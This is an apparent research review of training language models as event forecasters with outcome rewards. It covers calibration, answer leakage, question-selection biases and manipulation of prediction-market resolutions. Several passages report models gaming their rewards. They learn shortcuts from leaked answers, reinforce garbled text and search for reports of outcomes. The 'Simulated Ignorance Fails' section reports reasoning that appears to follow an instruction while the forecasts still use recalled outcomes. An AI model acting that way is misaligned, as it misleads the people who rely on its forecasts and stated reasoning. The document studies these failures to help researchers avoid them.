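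This doesn't explain why Levy's forecasters settled at 50%. At 50% the current odds are one, so the best-rewarded answer is still the true probability. A model that can't tell the questions apart does best by predicting the overall share of Yes outcomes, which is 50% only if half the questions resolved Yes. Xu and colleagues warn that outcome rewards can encourage this base-rate forecasting in some training setups. If the share in Levy's data was far from 50%, his models failed to learn even the base rate.

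### Forecasters that learned from outcomes

Several other groups have trained on outcomes without the division and improved their models' forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already been trained to reason at length. They used 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions with news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. In a second round they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last resolution in the training set.

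| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax also subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the spread. Trained on the original 10,000 questions alone, it scored 0.199. The score improved to 0.190 with both the extra questions and the combining of seven forecasts, so it's unclear how much the extra questions helped.

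The market was clearly more accurate overall, but the model's forecasts contained some information that the price didn't reflect. In a simulation with one-share bets on every test question, the model made $52 on a total stake of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied.

Turtel and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. The share alone doesn't prove overconfidence, since some events are nearly certain. But one of the ordinary GRPO forecasts was clearly overconfident: it described Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance as very unlikely, yet gave it a probability of exactly zero.

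Even without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote broken sentences. Training reinforces garbled text if it happens to end in a lucky forecast. For the larger run, Turtel and colleagues deducted reward for gibberish, text in other languages and missing explanations. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and 13.1% of the forecasts were extreme.

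They went through the questions only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. A model that remembers a Yes from the first pass gets the highest reward by answering 100% on the second, whatever the event's probability was. But Bereket and Leskovec made up to 16 passes through their gene data, and the models they trained without the division stayed well calibrated on new genes.

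*Future-as-Label* reported larger gains with fewer questions. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 automatically generated questions, using the log score as the reward and four rollouts per question. They tested it on 500 later questions generated the same way and on 293 written by people for Metaculus.

| Test set and measure | Before training | After training | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
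| Metaculus, Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Metaculus, calibration error | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.191 |
| Generated questions, Brier score | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| Generated questions, calibration error | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.170 |

Before training, the model scored about as well as one that always answers 50%. Its forecasts contained more information than that score suggests, because poor calibration made the score worse. Miscalibration adds at least the square of the calibration error to the Brier score. If the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies were similar in every bin, this penalty fell from 0.047 to 0.011 on Metaculus, a little over half of the total improvement. The rest would have come from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The same rough calculation for the 2025 study attributes only about a sixth of the gain to calibration, so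 outcome training can do more than correct general overconfidence.

### Questions with many possible answers

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduces OpenForecaster-8B, a model that learned mostly from questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The paper argues that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning still has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer. A bad guess at a name is much less likely to be right. A yes-or-no answer also carries at most one bit of information, while learning which of 16 equally likely candidates won carries four. However, the reward shows only whether each rollout's guess was correct. If no rollout names the winner, the rewards show that the guesses were wrong but not who won.

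For these questions, the model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. Its developers adapted a reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a study of how to train language models to judge their own uncertainty. If the guess has a true chance c of being right, the expected reward under each of the three versions they compared is:

> Accuracy only: c
> Brier only: 2cq − q²
> Accuracy plus Brier: c + 2cq − q²

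Rewarding accuracy alone gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly, because the stated confidence q doesn't affect the reward. The Brier and combined rewards are both highest at q = c, but they differ in how much they encourage a difficult guess. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average under the Brier reward and 0.11 under the combined one. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns nothing under either.

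In the experiment, the model trained on the Brier reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an accuracy term to the reward reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. The accuracy term therefore preserves honest probabilities while rewarding the model more for finding the answer.

The final training set had 52,183 open-ended questions and 2,000 Yes or No questions from Metaculus. The developers mixed the two because training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on Metaculus's Yes or No questions. On 302 later questions from other news outlets, the 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

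*Curating the Future*, the version of this work published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, emphasizes that training on unfiltered questions made the model worse because it learned shortcuts. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced better results than training on 30,000 from which the developers had removed only the leaked answers.

Ye and colleagues tried the method on GLM-4.5-Air with a newly generated set of the same size. On Forecast-Dojo, a test based on Polymarket events, the Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, a change within the margin of error. On another test, FutureX, it improved from 0.612 to 0.583. (These scores use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.) Ye and colleagues suspect a mismatch, because the method trains a model on articles chosen for it, whereas their test requires it to search. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast,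 including searches, compared with 12.4 for the original.

### One outcome, several forecasts

The paper's own method, AlphaBet, trains a model on forecasts made at about four dates for each of only 1,028 events. The model does its own searches, and its reward is the negative Brier score, so a lower Brier score is better. On Forecast-Dojo, the original model scored 0.731 and the trained one 0.626. On FutureX, training lowered the score from 0.612 to 0.528. Training on one date per event lowered the scores only to 0.668 and 0.540, respectively.

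The extra dates gave the model practice with different amounts of information about the same event, but they added no new evidence about how often events happen, because both versions learned from the same 1,028 outcomes. Trainers with few resolved events can apparently get more out of each one this way, though four forecasts of one event are still less useful than forecasts of four separate events.

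To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave different models the same sets of articles and asked for forecasts. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original's with the articles and 0.035 better without them. More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without any articles, which fits the idea that outcomes correct general habits first.

The trained model also learned to find somewhat better articles. All four models in the comparison, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, forecast better from the articles it found than from those the original model found, by 0.011 to 0.016. Outcome rewards can thus teach a model to search better, even though nobody scored the searches.

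### Win rates in place of single results

When an event has enough close precedents, the training target can be how often an outcome occurred across them instead of the single result. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, did this for American football, where the model estimates at each play the probability that a team will win the game. Rewarding the model according to who won failed because a single result was a noisy target and the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning.

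They therefore scored each forecast against the share of similar past situations in which the team had won. For example, if teams in that position had won 70 times out of 100, the target would be 0.70 instead of 1 or 0. For a 70% event, a single result has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while a win rate from 100 independent games has a standard error of 4.6 points. The gain is smaller if many of the situations come from the same games, since all situations in a game share its result.

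A trainer who bases the reward on the win rate in similar situations has to decide which situations are similar. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning because its quarterback is unusually good, but average teams in the same position win 65% of the time. The reward then favors a forecast of 65%. This five-point error is larger than the typical sampling error once the win rate is based on more than about 91 independent games. Xu and colleagues point out, though, that a win rate from only a few similar situations is still noisy.

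Singh and colleagues also trained one version of the model to give a probability without reasoning first, and another with updates that skipped the words of the reasoning. With the win-rate reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. It was better calibrated than a frontier model without special training, although the two models had the same Brier score.

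A simple table of past results also matched that Brier score, so the language model seems to have learned what the table already contained. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information from the game. If the user needs only win rates, a table takes less compute to run. The football results don't show whether a model trained on such rates also becomes better at forecasting events that have no table, which would make the method more valuable.

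Protecting the reasoning may have helped as much as the win rates did. Xu and colleagues describe how an outcome reward can encourage a model to argue for what happened instead of weighing the evidence it had. The garbled answers in Turtel and colleagues' work suggest that reasoning can also deteriorate without becoming more persuasive. But their *Future-as-Label* model was updated on every word and still improved considerably, so training on single outcomes doesn't always make forecasts worse.

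### Why the results conflict

The table compares Levy's experiment on real events with the studies that succeeded.

| Study | Starting model | Evidence the model received | Divided by the spread? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy | Qwen 2.5, up to 14 billion parameters | Up to five Wikipedia look-ups | Yes | 50% on every question |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | News headlines | No | Brier score 11% lower |
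| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | Dated news | No | 27% lower on Metaculus |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | Qwen3-8B | Up to five news passages | No | Competitive with much larger models |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | Its own searches of a news archive | No | 14% lower on Forecast-Dojo |

The division is the best-tested difference. Three groups compared training with and without it, and all three found that forecasts were more extreme with it. The division explains why some outcome-trained models are overconfident, but Levy's forecasters were underconfident.

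Too few outcomes could explain the weak result with coin flips, where the models had to learn exact answers from 512 problems. This explains the failure on real events less convincingly, because Ye and colleagues succeeded with 1,028. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either, since Bereket and Leskovec got well-calibrated forecasts from a model with 4 billion parameters, smaller than Levy's largest.

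The model's existing ability may matter more. The successful studies of world events all started with models that had learned to reason at length, and Qwen3-32B's forecasts contained useful information even when its probabilities were far off. Training could then improve its score by making it less confident. A model whose forecasts contain little information can't improve so easily, because it must learn to judge events from the same noisy rewards.

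The evidence may also have limited Levy's models. An encyclopedia article often contains little about next month's vote or court ruling, and if the evidence doesn't distinguish between the questions, an accurate forecaster will give them all similar probabilities. Levy suspected that a lack of information limited the models in his experiments with market prices, where models of different sizes stopped improving at about the same level.

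None of these studies changed only the starting model or only the evidence in Levy's setup. Training his models on Turtel and colleagues' questions and headlines, without the division, would show whether the models were the obstacle. If they still settled at 50%, the next test would be to repeat the run with a newer reasoning model of the same size.

The coin-flip experiment would take little compute to repeat, since Levy reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters train in two to three hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. A repeat should leave out the division, use several thousand problems instead of 512, and measure how far each answer is from the true value. A fair test of win rates would compare them with single results under the same protection for the reasoning. Questions about scheduled economic figures would be good for trying this outside football, because they have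 decades of precedents and the trainer can check whether the older ones still resemble the present.

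## Keeping the answer out of the question

If a model's input includes the outcome, the best-scoring answer is 100% or 0%, and a correct resolution rewards the model for finding the outcome instead of forecasting it. Ye and colleagues prove that the reward favors honest forecasts, provided that the model receives no information about the outcome beyond what was public on the forecast date.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between answers that leak through the material a model reads and answers that leak through its original training. The choice of questions can also leak answers, because a trainer who picks past questions can already see how they resolved.

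### Events the model already knows

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent its training data is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers publish the date to warn users about outdated answers, and that later stages of training may use newer text. They tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date Biden met Xi that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

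A model's release date is a safer limit than its supposed training cutoff. Qwen3's developers report no cutoff, and according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the models usually give October 2023 or June 2024 when asked for one. The weights were released in April 2025. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 and state that all the events came after the cutoff. That may be true, but the release date doesn't guarantee it. Their test forecasts start in February 2025, so some of the test events may also predate the release.

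Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on nine models, using 477 questions from forecasting competitions. The models' reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, but their forecasts still reflected knowledge of the outcomes. Reading the reasoning is therefore a poor way to detect this leakage.

A better check is to ask for forecasts without any news. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, did this for questions dated 1 July 2026, using models mostly released after that date. The best Brier score was about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, so no model seemed to have memorized the outcomes in general. The check could still miss a model that had memorized a few of them.

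Models also recall some events only partly. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) describe a model that recalled Anna Sawai's Emmy win but dated the ceremony a week late. They asked four frontier models about 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 and graded each model's recall. They then compared each model's forecasts on other questions with its recall of the ten most similar past questions.

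Forecasts were worst where the models recalled outcomes incorrectly. For each of the ten memories that was wrong rather than partly correct, forecast loss was about 0.02 higher. For each missing memory, it was only about 0.007 higher. The study is observational, so thin press coverage of a subject could explain both the bad memories and the bad forecasts. It also describes the forecast questions as still open, so the loss measures distance from the market price, not from an outcome.

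If the association is causal, it matters for training. A model rewarded on events it partly recalls learns to rely on recall, but for future events it can recall only similar past ones, which may mislead it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes enlarging the training set with poorly recalled events from before the cutoff. A trainer who tries this should probably keep the events the model can't recall and discard those it recalls wrongly.

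### Pages with later information

Trainers who supply news with a question often use a search engine's date filter to find pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the filter's cutoff to the day each question opened, collected about 100 pages per question, and had a language model grade each page for information from after the cutoff.

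| Measure | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly suggests the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One cause of leaks is that publishers update old pages. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Some pages have the wrong date. One supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. A CNN timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

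Older questions leak more because publishers have had longer to edit the pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues also tested the effect on forecasts, using 93 questions from 2025. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that gave or strongly suggested the answer. The clean pages hardly helped, but a developer who hadn't checked for leaks could have credited the whole improvement to good research. The typical effect of leaks is probably smaller, since the researchers chose questions with a direct leak and separated the leaky pages from the rest.

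Even without the leaky pages, a present-day search engine can reveal later events through how it ranks old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

A fixed archive avoids most of these problems if it dates each page by when the archive captured it, since text saved on a given day can't contain later news. Publishers' own dates are less reliable. In the news archive used in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), they ranged from 1995 to 2029. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a training environment built from Polymarket questions and 18.8 million articles, dates 58.6% of the articles by stated publication time, only 13.1% by capture time and the rest by modification time. An article published on Monday, edited on Wednesday and captured on Thursday could therefore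 appear, edits included, in a search dated Monday. As a precaution, *Forecast-Dojo* screens for leaked outcomes and stops all forecasts two days before a question closes.

Wang and colleagues date the pages in their archive by when they were captured, and rank them using only text from before the forecast date. They add live web pages after a second model has reviewed them. This model is given neither the question nor the answer. If it had the answer, it might remove a genuine prediction for being right, and the remaining evidence would then depend on the outcome.

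The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed. At that rate, a rollout that reads 20 reviewed pages has roughly a one in ten chance of including a leaked page, though the leak may be unrelated to the question.

### Questions written with the outcome in view

News articles are a convenient source of questions because they also supply the answers, but a question generated from an article can reveal its answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, more than 40% of the generated questions that passed the first filters contained the answer word for word, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid this. Rewriting or rejecting questions eliminated about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest.

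The wording can also reveal the answer indirectly, because news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from Daily Oracle, which is generated from news articles, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes.

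They trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions correctly, where always giving the same answer would get 50%. It got only 55% on Metaculus questions. Trainers can run this test on any question set, though some of the accuracy may be legitimate, since some kinds of events are more likely than others.

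*Future-as-Label* keeps the answer out of the question by writing questions only from articles published before the forecast date and looking up the outcomes separately. This also allows questions about events that never happened and so never made the news.

Filtering questions after the outcome is known can also leak information. To remove trivial questions, *Forecast-Dojo* drops an event if the market gave its actual outcome an average probability above roughly 95%. A question whose favorite averaged 97% is dropped if the favorite wins but can stay if it loses. The remaining questions with such strong favorites are all upsets, so training on them rewards a model for betting against near-certainties.

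This filter and a related one on price movements removed 188 of 1,965 training events, so the effect may be modest. But the test events went through the same filters, so the test score can't show the effect. Dropping every event with a strong favorite, whether or not the favorite won, would avoid the bias.

### Questions that close early

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve Yes as soon as it happens, but normally they can't resolve No until the date has passed, so the ones that resolve early normally resolve Yes. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler already knows the answer, it must be Yes.

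Suppose 1,000 such questions open on the same day, each about an event with a 30% chance of happening within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that an event hasn't happened after t years is

> 0.7^(t/10)

After two years, this is 0.931, so about 69 of the 1,000 events have happened.

| Years since opening | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Yes share of resolved questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
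| 2 | 69 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 163 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A trainer who collects the resolved questions after two years gets 69 correct resolutions, and the best-rewarded answer to all of them is 100%.

The bias is easy to miss in a mixed set. Suppose the trainer also has 1,000 questions with a two-year deadline, and 300 of them resolved Yes. The combined set is 34.5% Yes, which looks normal. But the deadline is part of the question, so the model can learn that questions with distant deadlines always resolve Yes.

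For questions about whether something will last, the bias is toward No instead. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a resolution by 2025 had to be No. They found that early resolution revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 and at least 10% of those in another benchmark, PROPHET.

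The remedy is to select questions by their scheduled close date. The trainer uses none of the ten-year questions after two years and all 1,000 of them after ten. That includes the 300 that closed early, because dropping them would leave only questions that resolved No.

The choice of forecast date can bring the bias back. If the trainer picks a random date between each question's opening and its actual close, 30% of the forecasts will be for events that happen. But the remaining chance falls as the deadline approaches, so forecasts from later dates should be lower than 30%. A fair method is to pick a random date from the full ten years and drop the question if the event has already happened. On average this leaves 141 Yes and 700 No outcomes, or 16.8% Yes. Using the actual close instead rewards forecasts that are much too high.

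### Answers learned from other questions

Turtel and colleagues found that a model can memorize outcomes if it trains on the same questions repeatedly. Even in a single pass, answers can leak between related questions. In Paleka and colleagues' example, a model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries.

Training in date order helps keep later outcomes from leaking into forecasts, but it doesn't fully prevent this if questions overlap. The model may learn an outcome from March before it makes a forecast dated February. Paleka and colleagues add that date order gives the model practice only at short horizons, because it has always just learned about the preceding events.

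Leakage may have little effect when the training questions are varied. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found no notable difference between training on questions in date order and in random order. Leakage seems more likely when many questions depend on the same event. For example, Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet uses each outcome for about four forecasts, so even one pass through the data repeats it. But their model also improved on later events, so it must have learned more than the training outcomes.

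### What Turtel and colleagues' safeguards miss

The table lists the main safeguards in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study of Polymarket questions and in *Future-as-Label* (2026).

| Year | Safeguard | Protects training? | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Only headlines from before the forecast date | Yes | Misdated headlines and rankings shaped by later events |
| 2025 | One pass in date order | Yes | Overlapping questions about related events |
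| 2025 | Selection by scheduled close date | No, test only | Early Yes resolutions in the training set |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 flags questions whose news contains later information | No, test only | Subtle hints, and any leak in the training set |
| 2026 | Questions written only from earlier news | Yes | Outcomes the model knows from its original training |
| 2026 | No articles with missing or ambiguous publication times | Yes | Articles edited later under their original date |
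| 2026 | Only events after the knowledge cutoff | Yes | The developer never published the cutoff |

The o3 check could also introduce a bias by removing more questions that resolved Yes than questions that resolved No. Events that happen leave reports that can leak, but there is often no report when an event doesn't happen.

In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues picked each forecast date at random between the question's opening and its scheduled close. This range is right, but they don't describe removing training questions whose events had already happened by the chosen date. If such questions remained, some would have been paired with headlines reporting the outcome.

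Both studies tested on later questions than they trained on, and the 2025 study guarded its test set against leaked answers much more carefully than its training set. That makes its measured improvement more credible, since leaks in the training data wouldn't help on a clean test. Those leaks may even have made the improvement smaller.

### What leakage teaches a model

A leak in training changes what the model does, and correcting that may require training it again, whereas a leak in a test only inflates the score, so the developer can test the same model again on clean questions.

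Suppose one question in 20 comes with a page that gives away the outcome, and every event has a 30% chance. A rollout that believes the page gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on the leaked question. An honest 30% scores 0.21 on average. Believing such pages therefore gains

> 0.21 / 20 = 0.0105

per question across the whole set. Correcting a ten-point error on every question gains only 0.01. The leak is also easier to learn from, because the page is always right. Its advantage reaches two standard errors after about 140 questions, compared with 336 for the ten-point error.

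If the model does its own searches, training also reinforces the searches that found the leak. Outcome rewards taught Ye and colleagues' model to find better articles, and they could also teach a model to look for reports of the outcome. No such reports exist for a future event, so the habit wastes searches. It could also make the model overconfident if it mistakes a prediction or a rumor for a report.

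A model trained on a biased question set learns habits that give wrong answers on new questions. Training on early resolutions leads it to answer Yes when the deadline is far away, and training on questions written from news reports leads it to answer Yes when the details are oddly specific.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* provides the best evidence that leaked answers harm training. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse, but training with the leaked answers removed improved it, with the same number of questions and the same settings. The leaks in that study were in the questions themselves. The harm from leaky search results is harder to estimate because none of these studies trained one model on leaky results and another on clean ones.

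*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests treating forecasts that reach 100% on training questions as a warning that the model may not be searching and reasoning well. A more direct check is to give the model similar questions that are still open and score its answers once the questions resolve. If it does much better on the training questions, leakage or memorization is the likely reason.

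## Who can change a resolution: people with a stake and the model itself

Prediction markets pay traders according to the resolution, so some traders can profit by changing it. They can change the event itself, put pressure on the source that reports it, or sway the vote that settles a dispute. A falsified report or a manipulated vote produces a resolution error. If someone changes the event, the resolution is still correct, so even a careful check won't reveal the manipulation.

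### Pushing a price across the line

Polymarket runs a market every five minutes on whether Bitcoin will finish the next five minutes at or above its starting price. Anyone who holds "up" shares can profit by buying bitcoin in the last few seconds, if the purchases lift the price to that level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looks for signs of such trading.

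The market took its result from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. The study measured trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, because Binance's price stays very close to Chainlink's. The study compared three periods: before Polymarket had any of these short Bitcoin markets, while it had only fifteen-minute and four-hour ones, and after the five-minute market launched on 12 February 2026.

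After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the final ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger than before. Pushing the price could most easily decide the result in the roughly 6% of windows that traders still priced near even just before the close, and there the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in the near-even windows reversed within ten seconds, and a tenth in the others, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted longer.

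Dai, Jia and Yu classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated, about 1,600 in all. The table compares normal windows with manipulated ones in which the late trading went against the favorite.

| Price just before the close | What the study counted | Normal windows | Late trading against the favorite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near even | Underdog wins | 41% | 65% |
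| Favorite at 90% to 100% | Favorite loses | 1% | 34% |

The 34% probably overstates what manipulators achieved. The study picked these windows because of their heavy late trading, and a burst of ordinary selling can also push Bitcoin below its starting price. Most of the movement didn't reverse within ten seconds, so some of it may have come from ordinary trading.

Hedging, another innocent explanation, fits poorly with buying in the last ten seconds. A firm that has sold "up" shares can protect itself by buying bitcoin, but it would normally buy gradually, and it has hardly anything left to hedge when one side is almost certain to win.

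The best evidence comes from two comparisons. When the fifteen-minute market closed, the late imbalance grew by only about 7%, and the study found no effect on the price. On 7 August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute market on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds moves this average only a sixth as much as it would move a single closing price. After these changes, the late surge in trading largely disappeared.

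Profits from manipulation also nearly disappeared. Dai, Jia and Yu had used trading records to identify 921 likely manipulators, who made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected these accounts for their past profits, but that selection is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

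### Why short markets and thin sources are exposed

A push makes money if

> shares held × increase in the chance of winning > cost of the push

when each winning share pays $1. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 shares, and a burst of purchases would raise their chance of winning from 50% to 65%. The burst is worth $3,000 to the trader, who gains overall if buying bitcoin at the inflated price and selling it again costs less than that.

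Manipulation costs least when few other people are trading. In the Bitcoin study, 56% of the manipulated windows fell overnight and 44% on weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of normal windows.

A push on the price is more likely to decide the result when the window is short, because the price has had little time to move away from its starting level. If price changes are random, the typical distance from that level grows with the square root of time. The chance that the price ends within reach of a given push is then 58% as high after fifteen minutes as after five, and only 6% as high after a day. The observed drop in late trading, from 50% to 7%, was steeper. That would make sense if pushing the price stops being profitable when it decides the result less often.

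Manipulation is most profitable when large bets depend on something that is cheap to change, because a small betting market limits how much a manipulator can win. In the median five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket, while trading on Binance came to $3.15 million. Changing what one person says or does can cost far less than moving the price of Bitcoin.

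### Events that one person decides

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, issued a staff advisory on this problem on 22 September 2026. It covers contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or physically interact with someone. The advisory doesn't ban them, but it presumes that they are open to manipulation and expects exchanges to prove otherwise, according to Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*. Staff will consider four things:

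- whether the person has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation
- whether others could pressure the person into producing the result they want
- whether the conduct is public and independently verifiable
- whether the exchange's monitoring and limits on bets fit the particular contract

Two months earlier, the agency had settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes how Santos, a former congressman, traded on whether he would attend the president's address on 24 February. He bought Yes shares, asked on social media which suit to wear to the speech, and sold at a profit when the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying No shares. On the day of the address he posted that he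 was watching from an airport, and sold those shares at a profit.

Santos agreed to hand over about $17,500 in profits, pay a similar penalty and stop trading for three years. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC enforcement brings another event contracts case* (2026) notes that he admitted no wrongdoing. The agency's finding was about posts intended to move the price, and Akin Gump reports no finding that he stayed away from the speech to win the bet. A No resolution would therefore have been correct, but the market's prices before resolution were misleading. Those prices could harm a forecaster that uses them as evidence or training targets.

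Advance knowledge of an outcome creates a different problem. *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000* (Binkley, 2026) reports the agency's finding that the operator, Gabriel Perez, made $107,500 by betting on words in President Trump's speeches between December 2025 and February 2026. He had to repay it all, pay a further $65,000 and accept a three-year trading ban. The agency accused him of misusing the speeches he had seen, and there is no sign that he altered one. His bets would have moved prices toward the right answer, but a model working from public news can't fairly be expected to match those prices.

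Forecasters do get questions of this kind, such as Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket question about how often Trump would say "Ukraine". A trainer can flag such questions before training by asking whether one person could easily decide the outcome. Trump could have done so by repeating the word. A central bank's interest rate or a national election is much harder for one person to control.

### Pressure on the source

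On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported in about 150 words that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem, hurting nobody. Polymarket traders had bet more than $14 million on when Iran would strike Israel, under rules that excluded intercepted missiles. Fabian's report confirmed that the warhead had reached the ground.

Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) retells Fabian's account of the following days. Strangers asked him to correct the report, at first politely. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. A journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the story. The acquaintance turned out to have a bet on the market and had offered to share the winnings. Then a man who said the report would cost his group $900,000 threatened Fabian's life,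 mentioned Fabian's family and gave him a deadline.

Fabian refused to change it. If he had given in, a resolver reading his article would have wrongly recorded that no missile got through. Three language models reading the same article wouldn't have caught the error. A trainer can reduce the risk by requiring two reports based on separate evidence, such as one from a reporter and one from the emergency services, and by saving each article when it first appears. A later change to the published article doesn't prove that anyone applied pressure, but it's a good reason to have a person check the question.

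The fake screenshot could also have affected a verdict without any change to the article. A resolver as careless about its sources as Bosse and colleagues' agents might have mistaken the screenshot for a retraction.

### A stake in the vote

Some of the UMA token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes have money on the contract they are voting on. The penalty for voting dishonestly is small, though having a stake doesn't prove that anyone did so.

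Suppose a voter has deposited tokens worth $5 million and holds Yes shares that will pay $200,000 if the question resolves Yes. The right answer is No. Voting Yes and losing costs 0.1% of the deposit, or $5,000. The dishonest vote is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 2.4% chance of changing the result:

> 5,000 / (200,000 + 5,000) ≈ 2.4%

The risk that the tokens will lose value is a stronger deterrent. If the scandal reduced their price by 4%, the voter would lose the whole $200,000. But this deterrent depends on other people noticing the false verdict, which is less likely in a small market.

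### What reaches the training set

A trainer who copies a platform's verdicts also copies any manipulation behind them. The table shows what a model would learn in each case.

| What someone changes | Is the recorded verdict correct? | What the model learns | What a trainer can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event | Yes | How often people manipulate such events | Avoid outcomes that are cheap to change |
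| The source | No | What the altered source reports | Use separate sources and save early copies |
| The vote | No | What the voters prefer | Resolve disputed questions again |
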